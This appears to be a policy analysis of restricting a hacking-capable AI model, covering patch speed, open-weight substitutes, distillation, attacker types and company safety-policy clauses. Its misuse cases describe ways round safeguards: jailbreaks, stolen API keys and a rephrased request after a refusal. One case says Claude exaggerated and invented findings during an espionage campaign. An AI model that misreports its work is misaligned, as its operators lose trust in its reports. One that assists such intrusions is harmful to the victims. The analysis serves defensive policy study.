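A result that costs ten times too much would come within reach in about 11 months, and one that costs 100 times too much in about 1.8 years. A result that costs 10,000 times too much, as on the shallower curve in the earlier invented example, would take about 3.6 years.

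These waits are longer than the open-weight lag. Over 4 to 7 months, a 13-fold annual fall in price reduces the cost by a factor of only about 2 to 4. An attacker whose current model needs 100 times the compute they have may therefore do better to wait for the next open-weight model than to rely on the average fall in price. The two trends overlap, since new models are one reason a given score gets cheaper, so adding them together would be wrong. We also don't know whether the cost of a working exploit falls as fast as the cost of a benchmark score.

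### Copying a stronger model

Rival developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. Restricting access makes this harder. If only the developer's staff can use the model, a rival can't collect its answers. Under vetted access, a rival would have to get them through an approved organisation. After a public release, a rival can collect any answers the safeguards don't block.

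Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable by training Kimi K3 on its best outputs, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, made by another Chinese developer, Z.ai, might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about this for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

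The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's test results support the accusation that Moonshot trained it on Fable's answers. The model did well on general benchmarks but never completed an exploit on ExploitBench. Fable's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so training data made from its answers would contain few examples of that skill.

The evidence is circumstantial. Kimi K3 would have produced the same results if Moonshot had put little effort into exploits, or if, as Clark suspects, it had tuned the model to well-known benchmarks. The timing would also have been tight, since Fable went on sale on 9 June and was offline for part of the following weeks, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July.

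If the accusation is true, the safeguards protected the skill Anthropic most wanted to contain, at least in this case. That protection may not last long. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2 had only two months earlier. Z.ai either taught its model to write exploits without help from the American models or got enough help from them despite their safeguards.

Z.ai was worried enough about the result to delay the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks so it could test and strengthen its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

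### What Glasswing's members found and fixed

The main argument for restricting Mythos Preview was that defenders would use the delay to repair their software. In the best example, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found in Firefox, according to FoxxeLabs' *Mozilla's 271-Vulnerability Fix*. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), by Mozilla's engineers, describes a flaw in the handling of tables that automated testing had missed for years.

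A number of these flaws would not have been enough for an attack on their own. They let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox only after another exploit had taken control of the process inside it. Fixing them still helps, because an attack that needs two flaws fails if either is fixed.

Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Outsiders can't check how many the partners have fixed, since companies often repair their own products without announcing it. Most of the public evidence therefore concerns a separate effort, in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software and reports flaws to the volunteers and companies who maintain it.

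The table compares this effort in late May and early November. The May figures come from *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) and from a post on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026), which quotes Anthropic's public dashboard. The November candidate count comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and the other November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

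| | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Seven months after the programme began, Anthropic had reported about one in seven candidate vulnerabilities, and maintainers had patched about one in eight of those reported. Schneier (2026) had already complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to understand why.

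VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, gives an even lower number of fixes. It counts 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, but Anthropic's dashboard shows 629. By VulnCheck's count, only 15 of the fixes came since September, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 new findings in the same period. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and found some of it justified, but some based on a reading that Anthropic's numbers do not support. Even if 629 is correct, most of the reported flaws remain unfixed.

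Dividing the fixes by all 37,966 candidates, as readers of headlines about the programme might do, is misleading because some candidates are false alarms or duplicates, and maintainers can't patch flaws that nobody has told them about. Maintainers also need time. According to Anthropic's May update, finders by convention publish a vulnerability 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Many of the flaws reported in the autumn were still within that period in November.

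Human work is the slowest step. By October, Anthropic's staff had manually reviewed about 6,000 of the 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities found, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service, OSS Scanner, scans projects for free if they sign up. VulnCheck objects that it shifts checking onto maintainers, and reports that the curl project decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. Curl had confirmed six others as low-severity vulnerabilities, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026).

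More capable models can speed up some of this work by raising fewer false alarms and drafting patches. But people who know the program still have to decide whether a change is safe. A longer restriction gives them more time, but it doesn't increase the number of people who can do this.

### How the benefit depends on patching speed

Suppose that a program contains 100 flaws that an attacker could exploit with the restricted model's help, and that defenders know about all of them. If they fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month, the number left after a delay of D months is

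100 × (1/2)^(D/h)

The half-life h is the number of months defenders take to fix half of the flaws. The table shows how many flaws remain when attackers get an equally capable model, for the shortest and longest lags AISI estimates.

| Half-life | Flaws left after 4 months | Flaws left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 1 |
| 3 months | 40 | 20 |
| 20 months | 87 | 78 |

If the flaws have a half-life of one month, defenders remove nearly all of them even during the shorter delay. If the half-life is 20 months, most flaws remain when attackers gain a matching capability, so the restriction mainly postpones the danger. The share of flaws left depends only on the ratio of the delay to the half-life, so patching twice as fast has the same effect as making the restriction last twice as long.

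Anthropic's open-source figures suggest a half-life near the bottom of the table. If Anthropic reported flaws at a steady rate before and after 22 May, maintainers had known about the average flaw for just under four months by 2 November. With 12 per cent of the flaws patched by then, the half-life would be about 20 months. This estimate is rough because it leaves out any fixes Anthropic doesn't know about and treats all flaws alike, although maintainers may fix the most dangerous ones first. For a well-staffed project such as Firefox, the half-life is probably much shorter.

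The example also leaves out the delay before users install a patch, during which they remain unprotected. Open-source projects often publish the corrected code before they release the update, and attackers can study that code to find the flaw. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examined 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and found a median gap of 19 days between the patch and the release that contained it. Companies typically take many weeks or months to fix vulnerabilities in their own systems.

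Attackers no longer need a restricted model to exploit the gap between a fix being published and reaching users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The attacks could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited the attacker's web page with one of these versions.

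Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 needed no human help during the attacks, though the researchers ran them offline and could not repeat the result with Chrome. The experiment shows how a defender's fix can help an attacker with a weaker model. GLM-5.3 might never have found these flaws in the original code, but the patches showed where they were. Each flaw that Mythos Preview helps to fix therefore becomes easier to exploit on machines whose owners haven't installed the patch.

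Attackers already move quickly once a flaw is public. According to the security company Rapid7, 71 per cent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). GitLab, a software development platform, patched a critical flaw on 17 August, and attackers began exploiting it about two days after the flaw became public (SecurityWeek, *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*).

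A better estimate of the head start would therefore measure the time until users install the fix. If defenders publish a patch in month three but a hospital installs it in month nine, the hospital is still vulnerable when a six-month restriction ends, and the flaw has been public since month three. Even so, the hospital is better off than if attackers had had the restricted model from the start, if they would have found the flaw with it.

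### October 2026

Disclosures of serious vulnerabilities rose so sharply in October 2026 that people began to call the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) lists new flaws in GitLab and one called PHP2Shell among the critical disclosures. 量子位 reported that AI had recently found a major flaw in the core of PHP, a programming language many websites use. Attackers had begun to exploit PHP2Shell by 23 October, according to *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026).

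The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) applies the label to two different developments, a wave of reported incidents and the discovery of flaws with AI. More disclosures can mean that defenders are finding old flaws before attackers do, which was the purpose of Glasswing. Successful attacks are evidence of harm, but they could have happened without AI, and a rise in their number doesn't show which models the attackers used.

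Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that disclosures had already jumped after Mythos Preview. The October wave came more than a month after GLM-5.3 became publicly downloadable. Open models could have put more pressure on defenders, but the timing fits equally well with better closed models, more people searching for vulnerabilities, and the end of many 90-day disclosure periods.

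Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had passed the same threshold and that little seemed to have changed in the month after its release. He thought a leak would have sped up a process already under way and caused more incidents, but not a disaster. After October, he largely stood by this view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

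The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show what would have happened in April. By the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3, defenders had been working with Mythos Preview for almost five months, and Mozilla and others had fixed many of the flaws that a leaked model could have found. GLM-5.3 was also still behind on exploits. We should expect a calm September if the head start worked, so the calm can't be evidence that the head start was unnecessary.

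The same reasoning makes it difficult to prove that the restriction worked. VulnCheck identified 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and found evidence of exploitation for only two. The fixes may have arrived in time, or attackers might have ignored most of these flaws anyway. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many of these flaws attackers could have found and exploited with their own models, and nobody has published such a study.

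### The cost to defenders outside the programme

When a developer restricts a model to approved organisations, it shuts out many defenders along with the attackers. In the first months of Glasswing, a regional hospital or small software company could not scan its own systems with Mythos Preview. These organisations could use Fable from June, but its classifiers could not always distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's.

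The decay example illustrates how this could divide defenders. If members of the programme fix their flaws with a half-life of three months and everyone else with a half-life of 20 months, then after six months members have 25 of every 100 flaws left and outsiders have 81. This makes it harder to break into a particular member's network, but an attacker who will accept any victim can choose among the outsiders, who are now easier targets than members.

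Outsiders get some benefit from the members' work. A hospital that uses Firefox or Linux is safer if someone else fixes them and it installs the updates. It gets no help with old medical devices or with software written only for it, which few people outside the hospital may ever examine. This gap is the strongest part of Schneier and Lie's case for including specialists in these fields.

Wider access would not have removed the shortage of people to check and repair flaws. It might have made the shortage worse for open-source maintainers, who would have received reports from thousands of users instead of from one company that reviewed its findings first. But owners of private software could have checked their own code without adding to anyone else's workload, so the argument for excluding them is weaker, unless there is no reliable way to tell them from attackers.

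Anthropic has since widened access through the tiers of its verification programme, but experts still consider fixing flaws the main bottleneck, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*.

Defenders can also use open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. But attackers get open models on the same day as defenders, so a defender who has to wait for an open model gets no head start.

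In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn argues that the release of GLM-5.3-flash, a cheaper version of the model, means Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak are running out of time, and that the hard part left is getting the fixes onto people's machines. Attackers and defenders may have the same model by then, but attackers can act on it faster. One critic of Delangue's argument told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

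## What a restriction changes for different attackers

Two models can score the same on a test but differ greatly in what an attacker can do with them. Usable capability is what a particular attacker can get out of a model, given the model's safeguards and the attacker's skill and equipment. Restricting a model may therefore stop a beginner but have little effect on an intelligence service.

### Why equal scores don't mean equal use

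A rival closed model may match the restricted one's capabilities and still have filters, monitoring and account bans. Testers often switch safeguards off, as AISI and CAISI did with the American models they compared with Kimi K3. An attacker could reach the resulting scores only if the safeguards never worked.

Account bans are a particular problem for attackers who make up for a weaker model with more attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of leading the developer to close the account. The attacker then has only about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding before losing the account, however many attempts they are able to make. With a stronger model that succeeds on half its attempts, the attacker would have a 95 per cent chance at the same risk of a ban per attempt. Attackers can open new accounts, but this takes time and gives the developer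 more to trace.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately avoids this risk. AISI points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor every user, ban people or withdraw the model. The released model keeps its refusal training, but this seldom hindered AISI when it tested recent open models. The developer of a closed model can fix a weak safeguard for everyone at once.

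### Running a very large open-weight model

An attacker can download an open model's parameters for free but has to pay for chips with enough memory to hold them. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K2, takes up roughly 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 500 gigabytes but may make the model less accurate. A high-end gaming card has about 32 gigabytes, so even the compressed model would need 16 of them. A server with eight data-centre chips of 141 gigabytes each would have just enough memory for the one-byte version.

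Few novices own such a server, but a criminal group could rent one. If each chip cost $3 an hour, the server would cost $24 an hour, or $576 a day. Someone would also have to install the software that divides the model among the chips, connect the model to a scaffold and fix whatever breaks. An experienced system administrator could do this, but many would-be hackers could not.

Smaller models are much easier to run but less capable. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) ran the small model GPT-OSS-20b on their own hardware for four days to sort about 98,000 discussions from cybercrime forums. About 80 per cent of the discussions it picked out were relevant, but it put nearly all of them in the wrong category.

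An attacker can avoid buying hardware by paying a hosting company per token to run the model. This is cheap because the company shares its servers among many customers. But the company can keep records and close accounts, so the attacker faces some of the same obstacles as with a closed model. A host may watch its customers less closely than a developer would, and a banned customer can try another host.

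### When a substitute cancels a restriction

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the British research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), considers a developer that wants to weaken its safeguards because a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues argue that total misuse would stay the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Restricting a model would achieve nothing under the same conditions.

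Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. They treat attackers as a single group, but whether the conditions hold depends on the attacker. The table gives a rough judgement for each type of attacker, assuming that an equally capable open-weight model exists.

| Condition | Novice | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the substitute | Sometimes | Usually | Yes |
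| Can switch cheaply | To a hosted model, but rarely to a private one | Usually, at some cost | Yes |
| Gains nothing from using both | Often true, because combining models takes skill | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The third condition can fail even when the substitute is just as good on average. One model may be better at finding flaws and the other at writing exploits, so an attacker with both can do more than an attacker with either one alone. But if the attacker needs a second model only for routine work such as translation, any public model will do, and restricting the most capable model makes no difference.

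### Novices

A novice may never have heard of the most dangerous model available. Williams and colleagues suggest that attackers might choose a well-known model over a more capable one, and discussions on cybercrime forums offer some support for this. Hughes and colleagues collected discussions from November 2022 to July 2026, in which users mentioned ChatGPT more than any other product the researchers searched for, although mentions of Claude rose rapidly in early 2026. Many users also asked for free access to "Dark AI" services, which sellers advertised as models without safeguards. The apparent developers of one such service eventually admitted that anyone could get the same results or better from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak.

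Forum users also found it hard to switch. From late 2024, they complained that ways around mainstream models' safeguards were hard to find and soon stopped working. Some turned to offline open-weight models, which Hughes and colleagues describe as slower, far less useful and demanding on hardware. The researchers, who began as critics of claims about AI and crime, were somewhat surprised to find good evidence that safeguards hinder novices.

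Many novices used no model for the criminal part of their work and got more use out of ready-made scripts that others sold or gave away. A novice who can't get a restricted model may therefore fall back on these older tools, which can still cause harm but won't find a new flaw in a browser.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, also found little sign that AI had made cybercrime accessible to everyone. Users talked about AI mostly when discussing tools and skills. In the stages where fraudsters carry out a scheme and collect the money, only 8 of more than 1,000 recorded events involved AI.

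Forum posts are an imperfect guide because people who have found a profitable method have reason to keep it secret. The discussions Hughes and colleagues collected also end in July 2026, only weeks after GLM-5.2 appeared and before GLM-5.3 did, so they provide little evidence of how novices use today's best substitutes.

More worryingly, Anthropic found that technical skill no longer separates high-risk users from low-risk ones among the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The difference is orchestration, roughly the ability to organise AI agents into a working attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who, working alone, used Claude to attack 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and got into at least 14. Anthropic presents this as a low-level attacker doing what used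 to take a team.

The two accounts are compatible because Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, while Hughes and colleagues describe what ordinary forum users do. The activist also built several tools for the campaign, so they may have been far from a beginner. A restriction probably does most to hinder people who have neither technical skill nor the ability to organise agents, like the untrained Anthropic engineers who got an exploit from Mythos Preview overnight.

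### Criminal groups

Criminal groups usually know which models are good and can pay someone to set one up, but the documented cases mostly show them using closed models from American companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on established commercial ones. Xanthorox, a toolkit the group investigated, ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini, although its sellers advertised it as a private AI running on their own servers. Its buyers had therefore not escaped monitoring, and Google shut down the accounts behind it.

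Criminals stay with closed models partly because they can steal access to them. Customers who build AI into their own software use an API key, a code that charges usage to their account. Anthropic found that affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, took such keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner paid for the tokens, and the requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

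A stolen key gives the thief only the access that its owner had. An ordinary customer's key doesn't work for a model under vetted access, so restricting a model greatly reduces the number of keys that work for it and makes those keys more valuable. As Anthropic widens vetted access from large organisations to individual researchers, thieves have more potential victims, some with less protection.

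A Russian-speaking criminal trying to get access to a pre-release Claude model stole keys from one AI company and then attacked about thirty others in four days. Anthropic reports that the attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the model and all failed. This is the most direct evidence that withholding a model can deny attackers something they want. The effort would have made little sense if public models had been just as useful, although the attacker may have hoped to sell the access.

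Withholding the model didn't stop this criminal from attacking companies with other models, or prevent criminals from using AI to develop new exploits. In May 2026, Google's analysts reported that a criminal had used a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that they believed AI had helped to develop. It was the first such case they had seen (Larsen (2026), in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*). Mythos Preview was then available only to approved organisations, so the criminal probably used a weaker model.

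### States

A state can easily meet the first two conditions. It can follow AI research, buy servers and hire people to run open-weight models, and some states could train their own. Yet state-linked groups have also chosen closed American models, even though the developers could detect and ban these groups.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

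Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The scaffold mostly connected Claude to standard security tools that anyone can download. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity and spent ten days investigating and closing accounts.

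Anthropic doesn't explain why the group chose Claude. Chinese open-weight models were already available, and using them would have kept the operation private. AISI estimates that open models were then 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks, so the group may have decided that a better agent was worth the risk of discovery. It may also have used open models for other work that Anthropic couldn't see.

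The same group would have a better alternative today, since the open-weight GLM-5.2 roughly matches Claude models that Anthropic released after the campaign. Denying this group the 2025 version of Claude would have mattered at the time, but would probably matter little now.

For work that requires less capability, a state can switch almost at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the refusal had delayed the campaign by two weeks at most.

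The user's reports also described teams that had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese open-weight models, on their own machines, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The user still came back to ChatGPT for editing, as Williams and colleagues would expect of someone who benefits from more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that the company was increasingly finding attackers who appeared to use several models.

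Attackers don't need a restricted model to write hostile posts, so the Takaichi case is weak evidence about advanced hacking. A group of Chinese-speaking spies, at least two of them university students, is a better test. Anthropic found them using Claude around the clock to look for flaws in security products and network equipment. With one workflow, they found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month, and the group built working exploits for several families of equipment. Like the other attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases, they used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which were all on public sale, so restricting Mythos did nothing to stop them.

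### One target or ten thousand

The number of tasks an attacker needs done also matters. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes between attackers who need a model to do a few tasks very well and those who want to use it at scale. If extra inference compute can raise a weaker model to the necessary level, more models become dangerous in the hands of someone with a few important tasks. Ord's example is a person seeking information about chemical or biological weapons. But the high cost of each task makes it expensive to repeat thousands of times.

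Suppose an attacker would spend $100 per successful attack with a restricted model and $1,000 with a weaker substitute. For one target, the restriction adds $900, which would not deter anyone who expects to steal a million dollars. For 10,000 targets, it adds $9 million. If each victim brings in $400 on average, the attacker would make $3 million with the restricted model and lose $6 million with the substitute.

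In this example, the restriction deters only attacks that would bring in between $100 and $1,000 each. Attacks worth less are unprofitable with either model, and attacks worth more are profitable with both. The restriction wouldn't deter a spy agency that wants one ministry's emails, but it may deter a gang that extorts small sums from thousands of shops.

Limited computing power has a similar effect. Ord calculates that if each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. An attacker with a fixed number of chips would have to attack fewer targets or take much longer.

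The calculation assumes that every target requires separate work. This is true of a long intrusion into a company's network, but one exploit for a popular program may work on every machine that hasn't installed the patch. If an attacker spends $1,000 on computing to develop an exploit and uses it against 10,000 machines, the cost is 10 cents per machine. Ord's argument is therefore less reassuring about mass attacks through a shared flaw than about attacks that a model has to tailor to each victim.

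Stolen keys weaken the argument too, because the thief doesn't pay for the tokens. However, the key's owner may notice the large bill from a campaign against 10,000 targets. Falling prices also shrink the difference. The substitute's cost would fall from $1,000 to $100 in about 11 months at the rate Epoch AI estimates for AI in general.

### What developers can't see

Most of these cases come from companies' reports of misuse of their own models. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. It wouldn't see what an attacker did after moving to a private copy of GLM-5.3, so we can't use these cases to estimate what share of attackers use closed models. The cases also overrepresent attackers who were careless or persistent enough for the developer to catch.

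In June 2025, Schneier predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that attackers would run their models locally within a year, where developers could no longer see how the models were used. Criminals and state-linked groups were still using Claude in 2026, so not all attackers had moved to local models, but nobody knows how many had.

It can even be unclear which model an attacker used. Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Anthropic also accuses Moonshot AI and DeepSeek of forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own. One of those customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. A person who says on a forum that they used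 Claude or DeepSeek may therefore be mistaken.

Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used Fable or Mythos up to August 2026. The restrictions and safeguards may have worked, but Fable had been publicly available only since June, with an interruption. Some attackers may have escaped detection, and others may not have needed a stronger model. Anthropic says none of the cyber operations it describes depended on an entirely new technique. Most began with familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, which attackers could exploit with the models they already had.

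## How company safety policies treat a rival's equally capable model

A company that restricts a model loses sales and frustrates honest customers, which it may not think worthwhile if attackers can use a rival's model instead. Several developers have rules for this situation in their published frontier safety policies, which tie safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. Some of these rules let a company weaken its safeguards once a rival has an equally dangerous model without those safeguards.

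### From a test result to a safeguard

For each danger it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI works out how a model could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

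Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more thorough testing. A model that crosses the High threshold needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI can release it, and one that crosses the Critical threshold also needs them during development. Limiting access to vetted users can be one of these safeguards. The group recommends what to do, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

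The number of tokens that testers allow can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. In AISI's example, the model's score rises from 5 per cent at 2 million tokens to 30 per cent at 50 million. If the warning score were 20 per cent, the model would reach it at about 14 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would measure about 17.5 per cent, and the company might conclude that it needed no extra safeguards. AISI therefore wants testers to publish their limits on tokens, steps, time and spending, so that readers can tell a weak model from one that ran out of budget.

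OpenAI tries to avoid this error by testing with the most powerful settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats the result as a minimum, because someone may build a better scaffold later. A model can therefore cross a threshold after its release even if its parameters don't change. If it is an open-weight model, it is then too late to add safeguards.

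Anthropic's early policy set aside a fixed 1 per cent of compute for drawing out a model's abilities. In October 2024, the company replaced this with a requirement to match the effort it expects from attackers, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It also admitted then that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, but said a serious underestimate was unlikely, and its page about the policy still includes both statements (Anthropic, 2026). Matching attackers' effort is a better aim than using a fixed share, but testers have to decide which attackers to match, since a state can spend far more than a novice.

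### The clauses on rivals' models

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic introduced a much broader clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published policies that included comparisons with rivals' models in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April.

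By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety policy. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. The policies do this through marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. The baseline could be a world without AI, but in these six policies it can also be a rival's model. The table summarises the wordings that Williams and colleagues collected.

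| Company | Date of version | What the company asks | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025, since replaced | Has a rival crossed one of our thresholds, or is it about to, without equivalent safeguards? | Whether Anthropic might lower its required safeguards |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Does a rival have a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards? | Whether OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under conditions |
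| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Do our model's capabilities differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security? | How well Google protects the model's parameters from theft |
| Meta | February 2025 | Would the catastrophe happen without this particular model? | Whether the model meets the critical threshold at all |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | How much does the model add to available tools, including open-weight models? | The model's risk rating |
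| Amazon | February 2025 | Does the model give material help beyond public research and existing tools? | Whether the model meets the threshold |

OpenAI attaches the most conditions to adjusting its own safety requirements in response to a rival's model. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival's system is as dangerous as it seems and lacks comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share evidence that they are. The clause allowing such adjustments still drew criticism when OpenAI published it, Fortune (2025) reported.

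Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, after Williams and colleagues' survey, and removed the clause on lowering safeguards. The version that took effect in July separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing safeguards whatever other companies do.

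GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The rewrite dropped this commitment along with the explicit permission to lower safeguards. Semafor reports that an executive defended dropping the pause commitment by saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

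Under the new policy, if Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, it can still justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. It must then publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report.

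An appendix makes two commitments in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its leading competitors can already make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their standard. Both commitments apply only to models that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, so a lead in hacking alone doesn't trigger them.

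The July policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy hadn't required it to restrict Mythos Preview in April either, so the company could release the model more widely without a clause about rivals.

By August 2026, OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) had still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind had already removed a line from its policy in September 2025 that made its adoption of safety protocols depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it kept its comparison with public models.

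### A substitute that needs 100 times the compute

None of the wordings in the table specifies a budget for comparing two models. Suppose a company's model can carry out an attack with $10 of compute, and a rival's public model needs 100 times as much, or $1,000. Whether the rival's model counts as equivalent depends on the policy's wording, and often on who interprets it.

Meta would probably count the rival's model as an alternative if the attackers could afford $1,000, because they could then carry out the attack without Meta's model. The answer would change if the threat were an attack on 10,000 small firms, which would cost $100,000 with Meta's model and $10 million with the rival's.

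Meta's wording also lets two companies with equally capable models each argue that an attack would happen anyway with the other's model. Neither model then meets the threshold, even though attackers need one of them. Some courts reject this reasoning. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who breathed asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could say the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

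The rival's model could satisfy OpenAI's first requirement, since the definitions of High and Critical don't mention a token budget. But OpenAI would also have to show that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, which would be difficult if they made an attack 100 times cheaper. Anthropic's old clause likewise depended on whether a rival had crossed a threshold, regardless of the cost, and had no separate test of overall risk. Anthropic only expected the increase in risk from its own models to be small.

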